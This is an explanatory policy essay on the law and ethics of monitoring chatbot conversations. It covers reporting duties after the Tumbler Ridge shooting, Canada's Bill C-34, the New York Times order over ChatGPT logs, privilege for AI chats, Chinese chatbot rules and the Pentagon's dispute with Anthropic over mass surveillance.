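The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government but not by private parties. Under the private-search doctrine, a company that scans its users' files for its own reasons and reports what it finds has not carried out a government search. But if the government encourages or takes part in the search enough, a court may treat the company as acting for the state. A law that ordered companies to scan everyone's messages could make them state agents in this sense, and defendants could then ask judges to exclude the evidence.

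Federal appeals courts have upheld the child-abuse law because it leaves searching voluntary. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". The distinction gives users some privacy protection, since Congress has not required every provider to investigate them. It protects users less if their provider chooses to scan everything, because the provider must then report what it finds.

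The distinction also gives providers an incentive not to look for problems, because a company that has to report every problem it discovers can avoid work and bad publicity by discovering fewer. De Mello Barreto points out that Meta reports abuse images it finds on public Facebook feeds but cannot detect them on WhatsApp because of encryption. Chatbot providers could similarly move to models that run on users' own devices. Some would do so out of concern for privacy, and an outsider might be unable to tell them from companies avoiding the duty to report.

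A reporting duty works better for known abuse images than it would for threats of violence. The images are illegal to possess, and matching them to images already on file requires little interpretation. Most of Anthropic's child-safety reports in the first half of 2026 came from such matches. A description of a school shooting is harder to interpret because it may come from someone planning one, a novelist or a frightened pupil.

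If a duty to report violence carries penalties, providers could report too many people. Suppose a provider expects to lose $10 million if it fails to report someone who later kills, while an unnecessary report costs it $100. It saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of killing is above 1 in 100,000. It might then send the police most of the 100,900 flags in the earlier example without reviewing them. The police, rather than the provider, would have to find the 900 people planning violence among about 100,000 innocent people. Penalties for careless reports and legal protection for documented decisions not to report would both weaken this incentive.

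California considered a different reporting duty in Senate Bill 1047, which would have given AI developers 72 hours to tell the state attorney general about a safety incident. The governor vetoed the bill. De Mello Barreto favours some central reporting because a user banned by one company can move to another. That is a weakness of private bans, but a shared list of suspects would spread one company's mistakes to all the others.

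### A duty to keep records

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep records of their customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above certain thresholds. The Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). According to de Mello Barreto, the court relied on three features of the law: the government could not see the records without legal process, the duties covered specific categories of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement.

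An equivalent law for chatbots might require providers to keep flagged conversations about biological weapons for a fixed period. That would preserve evidence and help investigators follow a plot across many sessions. But providers could not apply a reporting threshold mechanically, as banks can with an amount of money, because there is no comparable number for how dangerous a conversation is.

Chats also reveal much more than payments do. Americans generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they give to a third party, such as a bank. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended Fourth Amendment protection to location records held by phone companies. Lower courts now tend to ask how revealing the data are, how much they cover and whether people can avoid their collection. Chats with a companion app are extremely revealing, and hundreds of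 millions of people use chatbots. The case for protecting chats is weakest on the last question, since people choose what to type, but it will strengthen as employers build chatbots into everyday software.

de Mello Barreto suggests safeguards that go beyond those for banks. Automated systems would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, and providers would delete the records after a set period unless a warrant preserved them. The police could not use the records for other purposes, even if they came across evidence of another crime. That last restriction would do the most to prevent function creep, because otherwise a log built to catch bioterrorists would soon attract investigators of ordinary crimes.

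The Tumbler Ridge case shows how differently these laws would work.

| Legal model | Must the provider search? | Must it tell the authorities? | Probable effect in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted emergency disclosure | No | No | None, since OpenAI already treated the decision as its own |
| Reporting without searching | No | Yes, if it finds what the law describes | A referral, if the legal definition covered these chats |
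| Record-keeping | No | Only in defined categories | Better evidence after the attack, but probably no warning before it |

### What Canada has proposed

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026, but it has not become law. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before a parliamentary committee. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the committee had one day of public testimony left in early December and would turn to amendments in the new year.

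Under the bill, a regulated chatbot would have to interrupt a conversation immediately when a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously hurt someone else. The lawyer Sookman (2026) explains in *Canada’s Bill C-34* that the chatbot would then have to direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a human is available. Companies that break the law could face penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

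Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a civil-liberties group, describes the provision as a threat to privacy in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an article in The Epoch Times. He argues that a provider would have to monitor every conversation to find the few that qualify, and that a "crisis intervention service" might include the RCMP. He is right that the provider would have to scan every conversation automatically, but a filter can interrupt a chat without storing it or showing it to an employee, and the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) contains a section headed "Proactive search of content not required". His second point is weaker if Sookman has read the bill correctly, because the chatbot would refer the user to the service rather than send the conversation to the police.

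Neilson's concern about the safety plans is more persuasive. Providers would have to tell a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, what criteria and procedures they use, if any, for reporting a risk of deadly violence to the RCMP. This would not require them to make reports, but Neilson expects companies to treat it as encouragement, given the size of the penalties, and to send the police doubtful cases to be safe. The police could then read private messages that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's constitutional effects, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

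The regulator could reduce this pressure by examining mistaken referrals as closely as missed ones. Providers could also limit a first report to the user's name, the threatening messages and enough context to understand them, leaving the police to seek a warrant for anything else.

Soon after the shooting, the law professor Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that providers should be open about their practices instead of having a duty to report. Transparency would have exposed OpenAI's high threshold for reporting to criticism before the attack, when changing it might have helped. But a careful attacker could study published criteria and avoid the phrases that trigger a report. To reduce that risk, providers could publish only the general rule and the number of referrals, and the regulator could examine the details in confidence.

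British Columbia wants stronger measures, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies are clearly accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told the Canadian Press that existing offences and C-34 would be enough. He expects the bill to make such cases easier to argue in court, because it would define what AI companies must do.

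### The privacy ruling against OpenAI

In May 2026, while ministers were pressing OpenAI to share more information, four Canadian privacy regulators published findings against the company. They had investigated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that OpenAI had collected personal information from websites too broadly and trained the models on it without valid consent. OpenAI had also released the models before finishing a formal policy on keeping and deleting personal data.

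The regulators were less critical of OpenAI's use of chats. They accepted that training on conversations served a legitimate need and that its benefits were proportionate to the remaining privacy risk, partly because a filter removed some personal details. But the federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices found that OpenAI should have asked users for express consent. Many users probably did not realise that human trainers might read what they wrote.

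Dufresne (2026), in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, declared the federal complaint "well founded and conditionally resolved" after OpenAI agreed to further changes, including limiting the personal information it uses to train new models.

The ruling concerned training, so it does not forbid a safety log or a police referral. But it is in tension with the demands that followed Tumbler Ridge, because the same principles apply to them. If OpenAI has to show that it needs personal information to train a model, it should also have to show that it needs a year of flagged chats to prevent violence. It could probably justify keeping Van Rootselaar's conversations after the ban, but it would struggle to justify keeping every ordinary user's chats in case a user later became dangerous.

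OpenAI can meet both demands by collecting less about most people and acting sooner on the few cases that worry its reviewers. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has taken part in both efforts, first joining three other regulators in objecting to excessive collection and then ordering OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting.

### Proposals in the United States

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy institute ITIF, counted nearly 100 American state bills specifically about chatbots in August, along with several federal ones. ITIF warns against rushing and prefers measures such as parental controls. Several states have already passed laws on chatbots and self-harm. Sookman's list of their common themes includes intervention when a user may self-harm, but not reports to the police.

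The privacy group EPIC (2026) has published a model bill that would bar companies from giving the police access to chats without a proper warrant, so an officer's request alone would not be enough. Read literally, the bill would also have stopped OpenAI from sharing Van Rootselaar's chats in June 2025, when the police had no reason to seek a warrant because they did not know about her. A narrow exception for threats to life would solve this problem and keep the rest of the protection.

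### Whether people will stop confiding in chatbots

Neilson predicts a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful subjects such as history, literature, extremist ideologies and mental health because they fear that someone is watching. He offers no measurements, but the effect is plausible, and it could occur even if few people were reported. In the flexible version of the earlier example, an innocent user has a 1 in 500,000 chance of being referred to the police. Few people would know that figure, and a single widely reported mistake could frighten far more people than the odds justify.

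Fear of being reported would do the most harm by silencing people with violent or suicidal thoughts who want help. A teenager who is frightened by a fantasy about hurting classmates may tell a chatbot before telling any adult. The chatbot could direct the teenager to a counsellor, which may prevent violence that no classifier would have predicted, but a teenager who expects a police visit may never start the conversation. Providers could reduce this fear by explaining that they report people to the police only when they believe someone is in danger, and that a disturbing thought is not enough.

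Providers are well placed to measure whether a looser referral policy deters people from seeking help. A company could use anonymous summaries such as Clio's to compare how often people discussed violent thoughts before and after it announced the policy. It would have to separate out questions about the news, since a shooting makes many people curious about the subject. A lasting fall in requests for help, with no similar fall in other health questions, would be good evidence that the policy was deterring people.

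## The New York Times court order and other uses of stored chats

A court can order a company to hand over private chats even when nobody suspects the users of anything. In a copyright lawsuit, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and later to give 20 million conversations to its opponents. This is a clear case of function creep, because OpenAI had not stored those chats to settle a copyright dispute. A safety log could be demanded in the same way. Deleting chats promptly is a good defence against this kind of reuse, but it doesn't prevent someone from giving a scanning program a new target.

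### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of the newspaper's articles to train its models. Other newspapers and a group of authors have similar claims before the same court. During discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence, the publishers asked for chats in which ChatGPT had repeated their work.

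On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. Willison points out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that it covered temporary chats and paying API customers' traffic, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they are infringing copyright. People also delete chats about matters such as illness or divorce, and OpenAI had to keep those too.

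OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API use as affected by the order. ChatGPT Enterprise, the Edu version for universities and API traffic under zero data retention (ZDR) were exempt. The judge clarified at a hearing on 27 May that her order did not cover Enterprise customers, but she could have decided otherwise. ZDR customers did not depend on her decision, because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

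OpenAI's general duty to keep chats ended on 26 September 2025. A month later it still held a limited set of chats from April to September, which the Times wanted it to keep. Only a small legal and security team could open the system where they were stored. OpenAI no longer had to keep any chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, where the law gives people a right to have their data erased.

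### Twenty million conversations

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified consumer chats. She refused to reconsider in December, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024. Even the newest chats were therefore more than five months old when Wang issued her preservation order. That order attracted most of the public anger, but the publishers' evidence came from the tens of billions of chats that OpenAI, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), retains in the ordinary course of business.

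The two sides disagreed about how much of the sample was relevant. The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats contained relevant material, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI (2025) argued that it should hand over only those. Wang replied that the rest mattered to OpenAI's own fair use defence, which relies partly on how many people use ChatGPT for other things. This weakens OpenAI's objection, because the chats without any copying are evidence of how rare copying is.

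They also disagreed about what de-identification achieves. OpenAI removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but it told the court that its process was not designed to remove private details that do not identify anyone directly, such as medical information or a company's source code. It also cited the search queries that AOL published in 2006 with numbers in place of users' names. Two Times reporters identified one of the users from those queries. Wang relied on de-identification together with a protective order, which limits who may see the chats and what they may do with them. Ryan Kriger, a former government privacy lawyer, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that he could not imagine the lawyers trying to identify anyone. Wang had the stronger argument about identification, but the protective order still allows lawyers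 to read private details, such as a stranger's account of a miscarriage.

Discovery rules also require a request's burden to be proportionate to the needs of the case. OpenAI proposed searching the sample for the publishers' names and runs of words matching their articles, then using classifiers to measure what people did in the other chats. Wang thought the burden was already small, because the parties had cut tens of billions of chats to 20 million.

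OpenAI's best precedent was *S.E.C. v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which an appeals court overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations because the judge had not limited it to relevant ones. Stein said that case was different because ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) also accused the Times of a double standard, noting that the newspaper had called it disproportionate to produce 82,150 of its own staff's chats, and Wang had let the Times withhold them. Most ChatGPT users cannot claim the legal protection that the Times claimed for its reporters' work, but their chats may be just as sensitive.

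OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people, but it required the publishers to trust OpenAI's searches. The News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions in July, alleging that OpenAI had told the court it could not search its data efficiently when it had already done so. They also allege that it deleted billions of chats, replaced millions in the sample with others and blacked out so much that the result was unusable. Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the publishers have mischaracterised routine practice. An independent expert could have run the searches on OpenAI's machines, so that neither users nor publishers had to rely on OpenAI's word.

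OpenAI said in an October brief that its expert had found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The company was relying on a sample it had fought to keep private. The publishers, who dispute the sample, estimate at least 200 copies, but their count includes more than exact copies. Software can count exact copies without anyone reading the other chats, which supports OpenAI's original proposal.

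In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting in November for a ruling on whether they could win without a trial.

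### Warrants and subpoenas

Governments usually ask for one person's chats at a time. Investigators can use a subpoena to get account details, such as a name, and a search warrant to get the prompts and replies. OpenAI's policy allows disclosure only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety (OpenAI, 2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish the number of requests they receive.

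| Requests received | Account details | Content of chats | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The first row comes from an OpenAI report, and the latest figures come from its *Trust & transparency* page. Requests to the company rose elevenfold in 18 months. Some of that increase reflects ChatGPT's growth, but investigators have also learned that chats are worth requesting.

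The numbers are still very small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed the content of chats in 62 of 75 cases, covering 84 accounts. It disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests, so it does not automatically accept an official's claim that a case is urgent. Anthropic provided account details in 7 of 20 cases.

The copyright case exposed far more conversations than all these requests together, though without names. People whose chats are in the sample had no opportunity to object. By contrast, when a litigant in a civil case asks for a particular user's data, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify the user first where legally possible and appropriate.

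### The third-party doctrine after Carpenter and Chatrie

Whether American police need a warrant for chats depends partly on the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally cannot expect privacy in information they give to a company such as a bank. As Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) explains, the Supreme Court stated the rule in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which concerned the telephone numbers a suspect had dialled. If courts applied the rule strictly to chatbots, the Fourth Amendment would not protect anything people type to them.

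The Court made its exception for phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* because they show almost everywhere a person has been, police can use them to trace the past movements of people nobody had suspected, and people can hardly avoid carrying a phone. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided in June, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection to Google's Location History, even for only two hours of data. Police investigating a robbery had asked Google for location data on every phone within 150 metres of a credit union. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

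Chatrie helps chatbot users because it compares location records to the emails, documents and photographs that people keep on Google's servers and reasonably regard as their own. A saved chat is much closer to an email than to a list of dialled numbers. The government could reply that a phone records its location in the background, whereas a chatbot user deliberately writes to the company's machine and wants an answer, but people also write emails deliberately. The Court has not decided the question for chats, and OpenAI and Anthropic's practice of requiring a warrant for content does not settle it.

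Police might also seek to identify everyone who asked a chatbot about a particular poison in a certain week. That would resemble the search in Chatrie, and most of the people it identified would be students, novelists and worried parents. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) says the Court left other important questions to lower courts, and one of them is likely to be how narrow such a warrant must be.

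The Fourth Amendment would not have helped the users in the copyright case, however broadly courts read it, because it does not restrain a newspaper that sues. But Chatrie makes Stein's reasoning look weaker. He gave users' privacy less weight because they had disclosed their chats voluntarily, and six months later the Supreme Court declined to treat ordinary use of a phone service as voluntary disclosure.

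### Whether a chat can be privileged

Privilege keeps certain confidential communications, such as those between a client and a lawyer, out of evidence even when investigators have a warrant. In February 2026 a judge considered whether privilege covers conversations with an AI. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to outline his defence. FBI agents searching his home found about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

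In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's chats with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use it. Anthropic's privacy policy also allowed the company to train on chats and disclose them to others, including government regulators, so Heppner could not expect confidentiality. By this reasoning, users have a weaker claim to privilege when their provider reserves more freedom to share what its monitoring finds.

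Other courts have been more protective. A federal court in Michigan ruled the other way for someone who was representing themselves in a civil case and had used ChatGPT (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). A Texas court also protected a ChatGPT consultation in a commercial dispute, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes (גיל, 2026). The Michigan ruling can be consistent with Rakoff's, since a person without a lawyer has to do a lawyer's preparation alone. Rakoff also left open what would happen if a lawyer told the client to use the AI, or if the AI's provider promised confidentiality.

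After the preservation order, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a broader rule, an "AI privilege", and wrote that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". A good argument for this is that people who cannot afford a lawyer or a therapist already take their legal and emotional problems to a chatbot, and they may stop if an opponent can read the conversation in court.

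The law professor Ira Robbins, whose essay *Against an AI Privilege* Rakoff quotes, objects that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who can be disciplined. This is a fair objection to the comparison with doctors, but a weaker one to the underlying need for privacy, since people want privacy because of what they are discussing, whether or not the listener has a licence.

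A broad privilege could also hide evidence against the AI companies. The Tumbler Ridge families, for instance, need the killer's chats to show how ChatGPT answered her. OpenAI has also not accepted a doctor's obligations. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked a court to dismiss a privacy suit because the user had agreed that it might disclose her prompts to third parties. A narrower privilege would be easier to defend. It could cover people preparing a legal case or seeking medical help, exclude lawsuits about the chatbot's own conduct, and apply only to providers that promise not to use the chats for anything else.

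### Apple's plan to scan photos

A monitoring system can be put to a new use even if it stores nothing. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phones would use hash-matching, the same fingerprint comparison that chatbot companies run, and Apple could examine the matching photos only after an account had about 30 of them. Apple postponed the plan a month later, after protests from security researchers and civil-liberties groups, and dropped it in December 2022.

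In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues (2021) argued that such a system would be easy to retarget. A fingerprint does not reveal the picture it came from, so the phone's owner cannot tell whether the list contains abuse images or a banned political poster. A government could order the company to add the poster. Once the scanner is on the phone, only a policy decision restricts it to photos being uploaded to iCloud.

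Apple said it would refuse such orders and use only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries. The two-organisation rule would have made it hard for one organisation to secretly add a poster's fingerprint. It would have been little help if a country where the company wanted to keep selling phones had passed a law openly requiring Apple to search for the poster.

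Chatbot monitoring is easier to redirect to new subjects than Apple's system would have been. Hash-matching finds only known pictures, while a language model can look for any subject its operator describes in a sentence. Chatbot providers already scan messages on their own servers, so they would not have to install anything on people's phones.

### What deletion can and cannot prevent

Deleting chats quickly prevents uses that require old conversations. If OpenAI had deleted every chat after 30 days, the publishers could not have drawn a sample covering two years. But users would also have lost the saved history that many of them value. Much of the risk that people attribute to safety monitoring therefore comes from keeping chats for users' convenience. Even a provider that saves chat history could keep its separate safety records for only a short, fixed time.

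| New use | Does prompt deletion prevent it? |
|---|---|
| An opponent in a lawsuit demands last year's chats | Yes, if the provider deleted them before it had a duty to keep them |
| Police bring a warrant for last year's chats | Yes at the provider, but not if the user has copies |
| A court orders the provider to stop deleting | No, but text that the provider never stores is safe |
| The provider uses a chat for something else before deleting it | No |
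| Someone changes what the scanner looks for | No |

The timing matters because once a company expects a lawsuit, deleting relevant records can count as destroying evidence. Some users thought OpenAI kept too much, while publishers say it deleted too much. Police can also ask a provider to preserve an account's data before it is due to be deleted. Anthropic received seven of these preservation requests in the second half of 2025. Heppner's chats were in his own home, where Anthropic could not have deleted them.

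Deleting a chat may also leave behind copies the provider has already made for other purposes. The publishers allege that OpenAI had built an internal collection of about 78 million de-identified conversations before the Times sued, according to *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. If so, later deleting an original chat may not have affected the copy. To prevent this, a provider has to restrict who may copy chats and for what purposes, and apply its deletion rules to the copies.

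Retargeting needs a different protection, because a scanner that keeps no records can still report a union organiser as they type. A provider could publish the categories it scans for and let outside auditors check that the software uses no others. Users would then at least learn if the categories changed, unless a government had ordered the provider to keep the change secret.

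## Government control of AI surveillance: China's chatbot rules and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can use AI to watch people by making chatbot companies monitor their users on its behalf, as China does, or by running the models itself on data about the public. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 arose from the second possibility. Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said it had no plans for such surveillance, but excluded the company from its systems.

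### What Chinese law requires of a chatbot provider

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Together with several other internet laws, they cover a conversation from login onwards.

China's rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated text, images and sound, require providers to verify each user's identity with a phone number, an identity-card number or a similar credential. Chinese phone numbers are registered to named people, so a login code sent by text message is enough to link a chat to a citizen.

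The Cybersecurity Law also requires the provider to keep network logs for at least six months. It describes these as records of how the network runs and of security incidents, which does not clearly include the text of every chat. The Interim Measures forbid providers to collect unnecessary personal information or to illegally keep prompts that could identify a user, but providers' other duties make much retention legal. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment, which examines how they retain account names, times of use, network addresses and device details.

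Article 4 of the Interim Measures prohibits chatbots from generating several kinds of content, including incitement to overthrow the state, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. A technical document of February 2024, on which China later based a national standard, set tests for this content. It listed 31 risks and required a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. A model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a set of permitted ones. The permitted set included questions about China's political system and history, so a provider could not pass by refusing to discuss politics. Providers were also to suspend users who entered illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day.

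Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. If a user does something illegal with the service, the provider must warn, restrict or suspend that user, keep the records and report the matter. Chinese companies therefore lack the discretion that American providers have over police referrals, and must report even minor illegal activity.

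Providers must also prevent children from becoming dependent on chatbots. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft rule on companion chatbots went further, calling for guardians' consent before a child used one for emotional companionship, and for a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide.

### One system for fraud, child safety and censorship

Suppose three people are using the same Chinese chatbot. The first asks for a phone script for impersonating a bank. The second is 13 and has been talking to a fictional boyfriend for five hours. The third, a student, asks how many people the army killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

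The provider handles all three with the same system. The identity check links each account to a person, a classifier compares each message with a list of risks, and the log preserves the evidence. Only the listed risk and the response to it differ. The provider reports the fraudster's account to the authorities, reminds the child to stop, and refuses the student's request, perhaps also recording a mark against the account.

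Most people would support the first two uses. Fraud does real damage, and an identity check makes it harder for a banned fraudster to return, as the Tumbler Ridge killer did after OpenAI's ban. But once the provider has built the system for fraud, adding a political subject takes little extra work. People who make the dual-use argument usually have to predict that somebody will eventually add one. In China, the rules that created the system already list subversion alongside obscenity.

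A country that wanted only the fraud protection would therefore need to set limits in law rather than in the software. It could define reportable offences narrowly, publish the list and let users challenge a report before an independent court. Chinese users can complain to the provider and the regulator, but the regulator also enforces China's political restrictions.

### How much Chinese models censor

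In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate.

Training on Chinese text that was already censored probably explains part of the gap. But the Chinese models also refused more often in English, where far more uncensored text is available, and deliberate training or filtering explains that better. The models in the study have since been replaced, so the exact percentages are less likely to still hold than the overall pattern.

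The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. As an American agency, the center has an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with the academic study.

Some of this censorship affects people outside China. Someone abroad who runs an open-weight Chinese model on their own computer avoids the identity check and the logging, but still gets any refusals the developer trained into the model unless they retrain it.

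### Tools for monitoring speech

AI can also search for forbidden speech outside chatbot conversations. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a monitoring tool. According to the pitches, the tool would collect posts about protests in China from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms and send reports to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI described another banned user, who wanted help with a proposal for a system that may not have been built. It would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs and other people considered high-risk.

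TechCrunch reported in March 2025 on a leaked collection of 133,000 examples, apparently meant to train a language model to recognise sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. A keyword filter would miss many of these. A language model can recognise, for example, a complaint about a village with only old people left in it, even if the post contains no forbidden word.

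OpenAI found the banned users through its safety monitoring of ChatGPT, which exposed what looked like a government's surveillance projects. This is one of the better arguments for monitoring by providers, but it doesn't apply when a government runs the model where the provider can't see how it is used, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

### What the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept

The most detailed account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Its usage policy was looser than the public one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited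 lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put similar wording in all its AI contracts.

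Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

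The Pentagon had said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two sides still disagreed about what the law already allowed, and about who would decide whether a particular project counted as mass surveillance.

### How bought data becomes a profile

Police need a warrant to get location records from a phone company, but government agencies buy similar records, collected by ordinary apps, from data brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant to use data that anyone could buy. The National Security Agency (NSA) has confirmed that it buys some records of Americans' internet traffic.

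Much of this data carries no names, but connecting it to people takes only a few steps:

1. An agency buys a file of phone locations, each labelled with an advertising number instead of a name.
2. The place where a phone spends its nights is probably its owner's home, and property records give the owner's name.
3. The phone's other stops may include a workplace, a clinic, a mosque or a union office.
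4. Purchase records and public posts, bought from other brokers, add the person's debts, medicines and opinions.
5. A language model reads all this, writes a profile and answers questions about it, such as which people at last month's march work for a federal contractor.

The second step is easier than it sounds. De Montjoye and colleagues showed in 2013 that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people in a dataset of 1.5 million phone users. The Windows on Theory post *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an OpenAI employee's personal view of the dispute, cites newer research in which language models identified anonymous writers from their text on a large scale.

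Agencies could do most of this before, but only for people who justified the work. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst needs two hours to assemble one profile and a model can write one for ten cents. Ten million profiles would take analysts 20 million hours, or a year's work for about 10,000 people, while the model would produce them for $1 million. The shortage of analysts used to protect ordinary people better than any statute did. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it had permitted searches of Americans' location data only five times in two and a half years, but such restraint is easier when each search takes effort.

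Two civil-liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), told the appeals court how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect, and warned that applying AI to it is dangerous. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, surveillance and the next frontier of AI privacy* (2025), an opinion article by the head of an AI governance company, explains that language models can answer open-ended questions that a keyword search cannot, such as who might fit a certain description, so an analyst no longer needs to start with a suspect.

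Each purchase in the example may be legal, and no general American statute forbids combining them. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI enables surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". The phrase "all lawful uses" would have allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for anything the law did not prohibit. A contract that banned mass surveillance would have prohibited it even where the law did not, but only for Claude.

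The Pentagon reasonably worried about the same words, because "mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning. If officers bought location data to find out who had visited a foreign spy's flat, the file would include data on thousands of innocent Americans. Officers would want to know in advance whether that broke the contract, and Anthropic might disagree with their own lawyers.

### The measures against the company

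Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, even for non-military work.

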